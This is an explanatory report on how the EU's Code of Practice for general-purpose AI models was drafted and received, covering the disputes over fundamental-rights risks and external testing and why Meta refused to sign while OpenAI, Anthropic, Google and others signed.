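# Reception and criticism of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

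## What did Samwald's group write, and whom does it bind?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook that AI developers can follow to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the finished Code on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of these models. The Safety and Security chapter, the most extensive of the three, is only for the few companies with the most advanced models.

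Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and nine of them drafted the Safety and Security chapter. One of the nine, Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in biomedical research at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the working group on identifying and assessing risks. His group's share is fairly easy to see in the first draft but much harder to see in the final text, which appeared under all nine names.

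### What the AI Act demands

The Act calls a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market a provider. Most providers of general-purpose models owe little more than documentation and a copyright policy. Providers have heavier duties if their models carry systemic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

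Article 55 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Article does not specify how a company should assess a risk or how much risk is too much, so the chapter's drafters had to decide both.

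The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* describes two ways a model can fall under Article 55. Usually, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities because its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers* that a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. Open-source models with systemic risk carry the extra duties too, and their providers must notify the Commission while developing them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

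In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the 10^25 threshold (CSET, 2025). The list shows the weakness of using a fixed number when systemic risk is defined relative to the most advanced models of the day. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and no longer matches the most advanced models, but it is still above the threshold.

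The nine chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that few companies would be in scope, and in March 2025 they noted that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. In July, in their joint statement at the head of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they put the assumed number at 5 to 15 providers, but warned that, on some estimates, hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

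### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55. The Article lets them rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta therefore still had all four duties when it refused to sign, and had to prove compliance in its own way.

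Article 56, the European Union's *Codes of Practice* provision, sets the rules for making such a code. It requires the AI Office to encourage codes and lets it invite providers to help write them, with support from civil society, academics and independent experts. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. The chairs finished three weeks before that deadline. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, record that the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessment of the Code's adequacy on 1 August 2025.

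The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promised Signatories, the companies that have signed the Code or one of its chapters, less administrative work and more legal certainty. CSET went further, wrongly describing the reward as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Article 55 attaches this presumption only to harmonised standards, and the chairs had written in the preamble to their third draft that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

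Legislators have since settled the point in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and conferring no presumption of conformity.

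The Omnibus also removed a power that could have been used to strengthen the Code. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation, and so give it "general validity" across the EU. The Act did not specify what that would have meant for a company that had not signed. The chapter can still matter to non-signatories as a benchmark because, as CSET points out, it indicates the depth and rigour that regulators are likely to expect from a company showing compliance another way.

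The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Nine authors

The Commission named the thirteen experts on 30 September 2024, the day on which, Euronews (2024) reported, some 1,000 people attended the opening session. It divided the work among four groups. Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright and had no part in the safety chapter. The other three were:

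| Group | Task | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Working Group 3 | Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Working Group 4 | Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner known for his work on deep learning. Schaake is a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who now works at Stanford. Samwald's university, MedUni Vienna, called him a co-chair in its announcement of his role, *Matthias Samwald helps shape the world's first practice guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024), but the drafts list him as the group's only chair. In the same announcement, he named large-scale disinformation and the control of autonomous AI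 systems as risks to take seriously. He also responded to the charge of over-regulation, saying that one clear framework for the whole EU might cost developers less than the situation in the US, where states write different rules.

The layout of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives the best clue to who wrote what. Four of its 22 measures come under risk assessment, which matches the task of Samwald's group. They cover identifying risks, analysing them, collecting evidence, and repeating the assessment over a model's life. The draft's taxonomy of systemic risks, which has its own part, very likely matches that task too. Three measures on technical mitigation and eight on governance follow, under headings that match the groups of Bengio and Schaake respectively.

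The divisions between the groups then faded. The final chapter lists all three groups together at the top, and the nine signed their opening statement jointly. Bengio, Schaake and six others therefore stood behind the text along with Samwald, including any clause on risk assessment that critics object to.

### Three drafts in four months

Each draft drew on an earlier round of written comments. The chairs gave the comment counts in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

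| Date | Text | Written comments behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 427 submissions to an opening consultation |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 354 submissions on the first draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 336 submissions on the second draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | Comments on the third draft, due by 30 March |

These figures cover the whole Code, including copyright, so they don't measure interest in the safety chapter, but they do give an idea of the pace. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November, which left the chairs three weeks to work through 354 submissions and publish a second draft. During that time they also presented their work to the AI Board on 10 December and to a working group of the European Parliament the next day (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). Even so,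 the Code came out ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

The first draft was meant to have measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators for checking whether a company has met a measure. The second draft included some preliminary indicators. The chairs dropped them in the third draft, told readers not to expect them in the final version, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The third draft had sixteen safety and security commitments, and the final chapter has ten. The chairs also revised the list of risks and the rules on outside testing, and these two changes drew much of the criticism.

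### How the finished chapter works

A Signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for assessing risks and responding to them. The plan must be in place at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy. While developing a model, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute. It completes the full cycle before release and repeats it later if its reasons for thinking the model safe enough no longer hold.

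To identify systemic risks, every Signatory must consider four specified ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others, starting from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), and write scenarios of how each risk it finds could come about.

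To analyse each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its likelihood and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" rather than a number. The chapter also provides for independent external evaluators, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A company that leaves them out of its pre-release evaluations must justify this to the AI Office.

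The company compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance, including a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company decides what level of risk is acceptable. CSET still sees this as a real constraint, because a company that has fixed its limits beforehand cannot quietly loosen them when a release is due. This is only partly true, since the company can still update its Framework, though it must then record what it changed and why.

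**Mitigate.** If a risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users, and then repeat the cycle. It may have to hold the model back or withdraw it. Security against theft is a separate commitment. The defences must take account of attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to a million euros. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

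The company gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, with its test results and a detailed justification for why the remaining risk is acceptable. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version first. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved: two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

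Nearly all of this paperwork goes only to the AI Office. The public gets summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

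## Which safeguards were weakened between drafts, and which came back?

In the third draft, the chairs let companies decide whether to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. In the final text, they made companies consider these risks again but left companies a way to drop them before any testing. The chairs also strengthened the rules on outside testing in the third draft and kept them in the final text, with two exceptions.

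### Two lists of risks

In every version, the chairs wrote a short list of risks that all Signatories had to treat as systemic, and a weaker rule for other risks.

| Text | Risks every Signatory must treat as systemic | Rule for other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, such as large-scale privacy infringements |
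| Second draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories "commit to considering" a list that includes privacy and child sexual abuse material |
| Third draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation | A list for "potential consideration", which now includes discrimination |
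| Final text | The same four | Signatories must compile a list of possible systemic risks from five broad types |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described the discrimination risk as coming from "model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination". Its two examples were widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and a model that passes illegal patterns on to many products built on it. Privacy infringements and sexual images made without consent were on its longer list of risks.

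The third draft moved privacy risks from "additional" to optional and discrimination risks from compulsory to optional. It is often described as moving fundamental rights from "additional" to optional, which understates the change for discrimination. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, describe the new optional list, which also included freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. Caroli had helped to write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

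The chairs also loosened the requirements for optional risks that a company chose to assess. In the second draft, a company had to define the level at which each identified risk would be unacceptable. In the third, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out, the chairs kept these risk tiers compulsory only for the four risks on the short list. A company that assessed discrimination, for example, no longer had to define an unacceptable level of it.

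Some of the surviving risks changed too. Automated AI research, a separate risk in the first draft, became part of loss of control. The final text also defines manipulation more narrowly, as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". In the first draft, it included lost trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which a model could cause without anyone intending it.

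### How the chairs read "systemic risk"

The chairs' legal case starts from the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act. In outline, it runs like this:

1. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" found only in the most advanced models.
2. A risk that much weaker models also pose is not specific to those capabilities, however serious it is.
3. Weaker models also give biased answers and leak personal data, so these risks don't automatically belong on a compulsory list for the most advanced ones.

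The nine chairs and vice-chairs held to this reading after the dispute. In their July 2025 statement, they called this link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition and asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities" (reproduced on Zacherl's unofficial website, *Code of Practice*, 2025).

In an explainer to the third draft, they also wrote that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They argued that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model. In the draft itself, they pointed to other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

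The chairs had already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" among the criteria for the second draft's short list, which included discrimination. In March 2025, they applied that criterion more strictly. Their second-draft examples of discrimination depended mostly on how widely people used a model, and wide use alone no longer seems to have been enough.

### The case for compulsory assessment of rights

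The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, replied on 18 March in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A week later, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council.

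The negotiators accused the chairs of confusing which models the rules cover with which risks a provider must assess. Under the Act, whether a model is covered depends on its capabilities or on its impact and reach. The negotiators argued that the provider of a covered model must then assess all the kinds of risk in the definition, including those to fundamental rights, with no further filter. They added that a code of practice cannot narrow what legislators agreed.

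Much of the argument depends on recital 110, whose examples of systemic risks include harmful bias and discrimination, threats to privacy, and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the legislators took this recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for AI developers. This is relevant because the drafters of a code must take international approaches into account under Article 56. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also noted that the International AI Safety Report, edited by Yoshua Bengio, one of the three chairs, covers bias and privacy among the risks of general-purpose AI.

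CDT made a different argument, which holds even if the chairs are right about the definition. It cited research on prejudice against African-American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans. Larger models understood the dialect better, but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This suggests that at least some discrimination grows with capability, which weakens the idea that discrimination is an old problem that goes away as models improve. It doesn't quite prove that the risk is *specific* to the most advanced models, since smaller ones showed prejudice too.

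CDT also went through the laws that the chairs wanted to rely on:

- **Other parts of the AI Act.** Most of its protections for rights apply to finished AI systems. A company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model can redesign the product, but usually not the model.
- **GDPR.** Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model.
- **Digital Services Act.** Its risk assessments bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.
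- **Digital Markets Act.** It applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights.

This is a good answer to the claim that other laws already cover the matter. It doesn't settle what "systemic risk" means, because a gap in the law alone is not a reason to read one definition broadly.

*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) is a letter replying to the explainer, signed by sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation. They wrote that only one of the industry frameworks the chairs cited tried to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Basing the Code on those frameworks would therefore carry over their gaps. The signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

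On the definition alone, the chairs have the better argument. The words "specific to" have to mean something, and a recital can help explain an article but can't override it. The negotiators' later statements about what they intended also carry limited weight, because EU courts look mainly at a law's wording, context and purpose.

The context supports the critics more. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model for "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, and the criteria include the number of users. If the Commission designated a popular but less advanced model because of its reach, its provider might have no systemic risks to assess on a strict version of the chairs' reading, which would make the designation pointless. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted that.

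### Hugging Face's opposite complaint

In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comment on the third draft, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, accepted cyber offence as a risk that developers can measure and reduce. It wanted the chairs to move the other three risks on the mandatory list to the optional list, at least until a review in two years.

It objected on grounds of evidence, citing a study that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time, and called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It also complained that developers would decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" and as "manipulation". It argued that a large company could produce results that looked relevant, while a small open developer that relied on shared scientific methods would have no accepted way to show that it had done enough.

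The company was judging the models of early 2025, but a list meant for future models has to include dangers that haven't happened yet. Later events gave more support to the point about definitions. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of Signatories was still discussing how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios at its third meeting, after the Code was in use.

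Hugging Face and the rights groups wanted opposite changes to the short list, but both complained that the chairs had put less certain future dangers ahead of harms that people were already suffering.

### What came back in July

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), keeps the four compulsory risks, now called specified systemic risks and set out in Appendix 1.4. The main change is in Measure 2.1, which also requires every Signatory to draw up its own list of possible systemic risks, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights.

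Appendix 1.1 also gives examples that Signatories "will draw upon" for this list, including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. The third draft listed these risks for "potential consideration", whereas companies now have to consider them.

But the chairs kept their legal reading. Once a company has its list of risks, it analyses each one and decides which are systemic. Appendix 1.2.1 turns the Act's definition into three "essential characteristics" that a systemic risk must have: a specific link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the ability to spread at scale. The first is the filter that the negotiators had rejected. The chairs did move towards their critics in one other place. They added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement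 of fundamental rights", which were missing from the second draft, to the final list of model capabilities that may be a source of systemic risk. In doing so, they accepted that a threat to rights can come from what a model is able to do, and so can pass the filter.

Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, had signed the March letter. He and Michael McNamara, his co-chair on the Parliament's AI working group, welcomed the final Code as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. They said lobbying had shaped the drafting but the result still struck a balance, including on fundamental rights, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

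### One risk through two texts

Suppose a company has a new model that ranks job applicants, and it tends to mark down people who write in a minority dialect.

The third draft listed discrimination as an optional risk, so a company could stop assessing it almost at once. CDT read the draft as telling companies to consider optional risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, and to select them for further assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. A company that selected discrimination still didn't have to define risk tiers for it.

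Under the final text, the company has more to do:

1. **Compile the list.** Non-discrimination is one of the examples the company must draw upon, so it has to ask whether its model could pose this risk.
2. **Look at the sources.** Appendix 1.3.2 names "discriminatory bias" as a tendency of models that can give rise to systemic risk. The company has to take this into account.
3. **Apply the three characteristics.** If many employers use the model, the impact may well be significant and spread at scale. But the company can argue that a far weaker model would show the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. **This is where discrimination may still drop out.**
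4. **Assess it, if it stays.** Discrimination then goes through the same analysis as the four compulsory risks.

The research CDT cited would matter at the third step. If the company's own tests showed that the bias got worse as its models became more capable, the bias would be harder to dismiss as an old problem. The company also has to document how it identified risks when it reports to the AI Office, which could challenge a weak argument.

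Some discrimination could also fall under the compulsory risk of harmful manipulation, whose definition mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as ethnicity or religion. That could cover a model that helped somebody manipulate voters based on their ethnicity, but not the biased hiring tool, because nobody is using the tool to distort what people believe or do.

### Who tests the model?

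The second provision is independent external testing, in which outsiders check what a company's model can do. In the first draft, the chairs asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", but under a commitment that applied only "as appropriate". They also asked readers how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry", since few organisations could do this work. In the second draft, they gave external assessment its own commitment, with a decision tree to determine when a company needed it.

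The third draft was firmer on external testing. It required companies to obtain an independent external assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe", and to help outsiders explore the model afterwards. CDT, which was very critical of the draft on rights, welcomed this as a stronger requirement.

Samwald and his fellow chairs kept the requirement for independent testing in Appendix 3.5 of the final text. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies.

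**The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.** The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and have no known differences from the reference model that would materially increase the risk. A company can't easily use this for a new flagship model that is more capable than any before it, so it is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions.

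The choice of reference model is the weak point. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can qualify, even if nobody outside the company tested it, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

A company that can't find a qualified evaluator may release its model without outside tests, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it finds. This exception answers a question the chairs asked in the first draft.

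The third draft called for outsiders to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but Appendix 3.5 of the final version covers only the evaluations. An evaluator might therefore find that a model can help with a cyberattack but have no say in whether the company's limit for that risk makes sense.

The conditions for the tests themselves are fairly strong. Evaluators must get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The chairs considered at least 20 business days an appropriate testing period for most risks. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

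### Does the Act allow compulsory outside testing?

Companies objected that the chairs had gone beyond the law. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model and carry out adversarial testing, but doesn't require an outsider to do either. Recital 114 mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives, to be used as appropriate. On this view, a code that explains how to comply with Article 55 should not turn one of those options into a duty.

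On 25 June 2025, two weeks before the Code was published, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu signed a letter in favour of mandatory third-party testing. The argument for such testing is that a company that wants to release a model has a reason not to look too hard for problems, and the AI Office can't easily tell a careful internal test from a careless one.

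The companies are right that the Act doesn't expressly require outside testing. But the Code is voluntary, and a provider that dislikes Appendix 3.5 can try to show compliance another way. Their objection would be stronger if the AI Office refused to accept good internal tests from a company that hadn't signed.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video and technology, was dissatisfied with the final text, while Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, approved of it.

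One of CDT's complaints about the third draft was that outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified, and did not have to look for any it had missed. The complaint also applies to the final text, where Appendix 3.5 ties each evaluation to a systemic risk. If the company in the hiring example decides that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, no outside evaluator has to test for it.

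The first draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive parts removed. In the third draft, the chairs limited publication to what was necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks. CDT objected that this made secrecy the default, but the limit stayed in the final text.

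## Why did Meta refuse to sign when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed?

Meta gave only general reasons for refusing, and several companies that signed had similar complaints. Meta probably objected mainly to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Code's chairs had no power to change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already did much of what the Safety and Security chapter requires, and they could expect easier dealings with the regulator if they signed.

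### Meta's reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reports his objections that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that build products on it. Kaplan named no provision of the safety chapter, and Meta doesn't appear to have named one since.

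Ania Helseth, who works on AI policy for Meta in Brussels, had said more in an interview for Hogan Lovells' *HL Influencers* before the final text came out. She thought the Act was already somewhat outdated and complained that its negotiators had added the rules for general-purpose models almost at the last moment. She wanted a pause before deciding whether these models needed regulation, self-regulation or something else. She also objected that so many people had a say in drafting the Code that companies struggled to be heard, although only companies would have to comply. She didn't name a safety measure either.

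If these were Meta's real objections, better drafting of the chapter would probably not have persuaded it to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, point out that Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. That announcement may have been less firm than they suggest, because Helseth said that spring or summer that Meta was still waiting for the final draft.

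Meta may also have had a practical reason that it didn't give. In 2025 it let anyone download its main models. The chapter may require a company to withdraw a model, and a company can remove a model from its own servers but can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. But Mistral, a French developer that also publishes downloadable models, did sign.

### Does the chapter go beyond the Act?

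Two papers in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, make Kaplan's charge in much more detail. They respond to the Code's second and third drafts, and neither names the company or association behind it. The second paper describes how research and security teams in large organisations share the work of testing, which suggests that a big developer or a group speaking for one wrote it.

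The main complaint in both papers, apart from compulsory outside testing, is that the chairs confused models with AI systems, the finished products built on models. The Act has separate rules for systems, so the filers wanted the Code to cover only what a developer can test and fix in the model itself.

The chairs accepted the distinction but made no substantive concession. The final text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, states that the chapter applies to models and not to systems. But a company must still consider the software and computing power that people are likely to use with its model, as far as it can reasonably foresee. If it sells its own products built on the model, it must also monitor the model inside those products.

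Article 55 supports the chairs here, because it covers systemic risks from the *use* of a model as well as its development. A company can't judge how much a model would help a hacker without considering the tools the hacker could connect to it. The filers have a stronger case on products that other companies build, because a model developer may know little about them, but the words "reasonably foreseeable" partly address this objection.

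The second paper also called for removing harmful manipulation from the compulsory list. It argued that manipulation depends on how a company deploys a model, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The chairs had used much the same reasoning to make discrimination optional, but they didn't accept it for manipulation. They could answer that persuasive ability grows with a model's general capability, but research that the Center for Democracy and Technology cited suggests that some kinds of prejudice do too.

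The companies had a stronger case on "near misses", events that could have become serious incidents but didn't, because Article 55 requires reports only on serious incidents. The reporting deadlines in the final text also apply only to serious incidents. But a company must still take near misses into account when it looks for systemic risks, and a near miss can be a reason to review its whole Framework.

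### Is it too prescriptive?

The second paper objected that the third draft set qualifications, such as a PhD, for the people who test models inside a company. It argued that nobody had shown these qualifications made for better testing, and that they could shut out good people with other backgrounds.

Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but doesn't specify who should do it. In the final text, the chairs kept the PhD as one of several "indicative" qualifications. Evaluators can instead qualify through equivalent engineering experience, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used test. The complaint was fair, and the change largely resolves it.

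The two papers contain several other complaints about detail:

| Complaint | Final text |
|---|---|
| Companies had to commit a set percentage of engineering hours (second draft) | "Adequate" staffing and engineering budgets |
| Companies had to report every six months on whether their safety plans were adequate and whether they followed them (second draft) | A review every 12 months, or sooner if a company has reason to doubt its plan |
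| Companies had to assess a new model's risks within four weeks of notifying the Commission, often before training ended (third draft) | The general Framework is due by then; the report on the model comes at release |
| Companies had to test multilingual models in all major European languages (third draft) | No list of languages |
| Security rules were too specific (second draft) | Still specific, but companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives |

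Companies got all or part of what they wanted on each of these points. The security rules are still the most detailed part of the chapter. They include encrypting stored models with at least 256-bit strength and keeping the keys on a dedicated security chip.

Twelve European digital associations had called the third draft encouraging but too heavy on reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In its press release *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German digital association Bitkom found the final Code simpler and closer to the Act than the first drafts, but still warned of difficult risk assessments and a lot of bureaucracy.

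### Does it create legal uncertainty?

Kaplan's other ground is harder to judge because he gave no examples, but the final text does contain many terms that are open to interpretation. The chairs defined "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. Signatories also agree to read every measure in light of the chapter's purpose. A company's lawyers could reasonably worry about how the AI Office will interpret the text.

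But some of this uncertainty comes from changes that companies asked for. A requirement for "adequate" staffing gives companies more freedom than a fixed percentage of engineering hours, but makes it harder for them to tell whether they have complied.

Refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty either, because Meta must still satisfy Article 55 and has no agreed text to point to as a way of showing that it does. After the refusal, a Commission spokesperson called the Code a "solid benchmark" and warned that companies choosing other means of compliance risked closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

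### Europe's competitiveness and the two-year pause

The broadest objection was economic. *A CoP that works for Europe*, an industry paper from April 2025, drew on Mario Draghi's report on the EU's weak competitiveness and argued that decisions on AI governance could affect how much Europe benefits from AI for decades.

On 3 July 2025, 46 chief executives asked the EU for a two-year pause on the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems (Caroli and Uuk, 2025, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*). Three days earlier, 33 start-up founders and investors had complained that companies couldn't comply with rules that didn't yet exist "in workable form".

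That second complaint was reasonable at the time, because the Code was overdue and the duties were about a month away. But participants in the drafting saw an overview of the final text on the day of the chief executives' letter, and the Commission published the full text a week later. The Commission rejected the request for a delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

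The safety chapter would also affect the companies behind the request in different ways. ASML makes chipmaking machines and Airbus makes aircraft, so it would affect them mainly through the models they buy. Mistral, whose chief executive Arthur Mensch signed the letter, develops models itself. Caroli and Uuk note that only three months earlier, Mensch had said publicly that regulation was not Europe's problem.

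Google and Anthropic both cited forecasts that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. These forecasts are about the value of using AI. Neither company estimated how much of that value Europe would lose because of the safety chapter, so the figures don't show that the chapter's burden is too high.

### Why the others signed

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to signing, and OpenAI became the second on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral had asked for a pause only about a week before it backed the Code. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want later deadlines and still prefer to sign once it knows the deadlines won't move.

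OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the text. Its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, presented the Code as consistent with what OpenAI already did, including its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing serious risks from its models. Most of the announcement was about business, such as data centres, education and work with European governments. OpenAI complained that regulation had too often received the most attention in Europe, and wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups.

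Anthropic was more positive about the safety chapter itself. It supported public rules on how companies assess risk, and noted that the chapter built on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. But it said the rules had to be flexible because methods for assessing these risks were still developing. Anthropic had already revised its own policy several times in under two years.

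Of the three companies that signed, Google criticized the code the most. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final version was better than earlier ones but feared departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. The copyright complaint does not concern the safety chapter, but the other two could, because the chapter requires a company to finish its risk assessment before releasing a model and to give the AI Office a detailed report.

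Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in an interview on 18 July that the company would probably sign, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (*Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, The Star, 2025). On 31 July, Microsoft's head of European government affairs, Nanna-Louise Linde, confirmed the decision to sign. She wanted to build trust in Microsoft's models and show that the company complied with EU law, but said the Act "would benefit from simplification" (CIO Dive, 2025).

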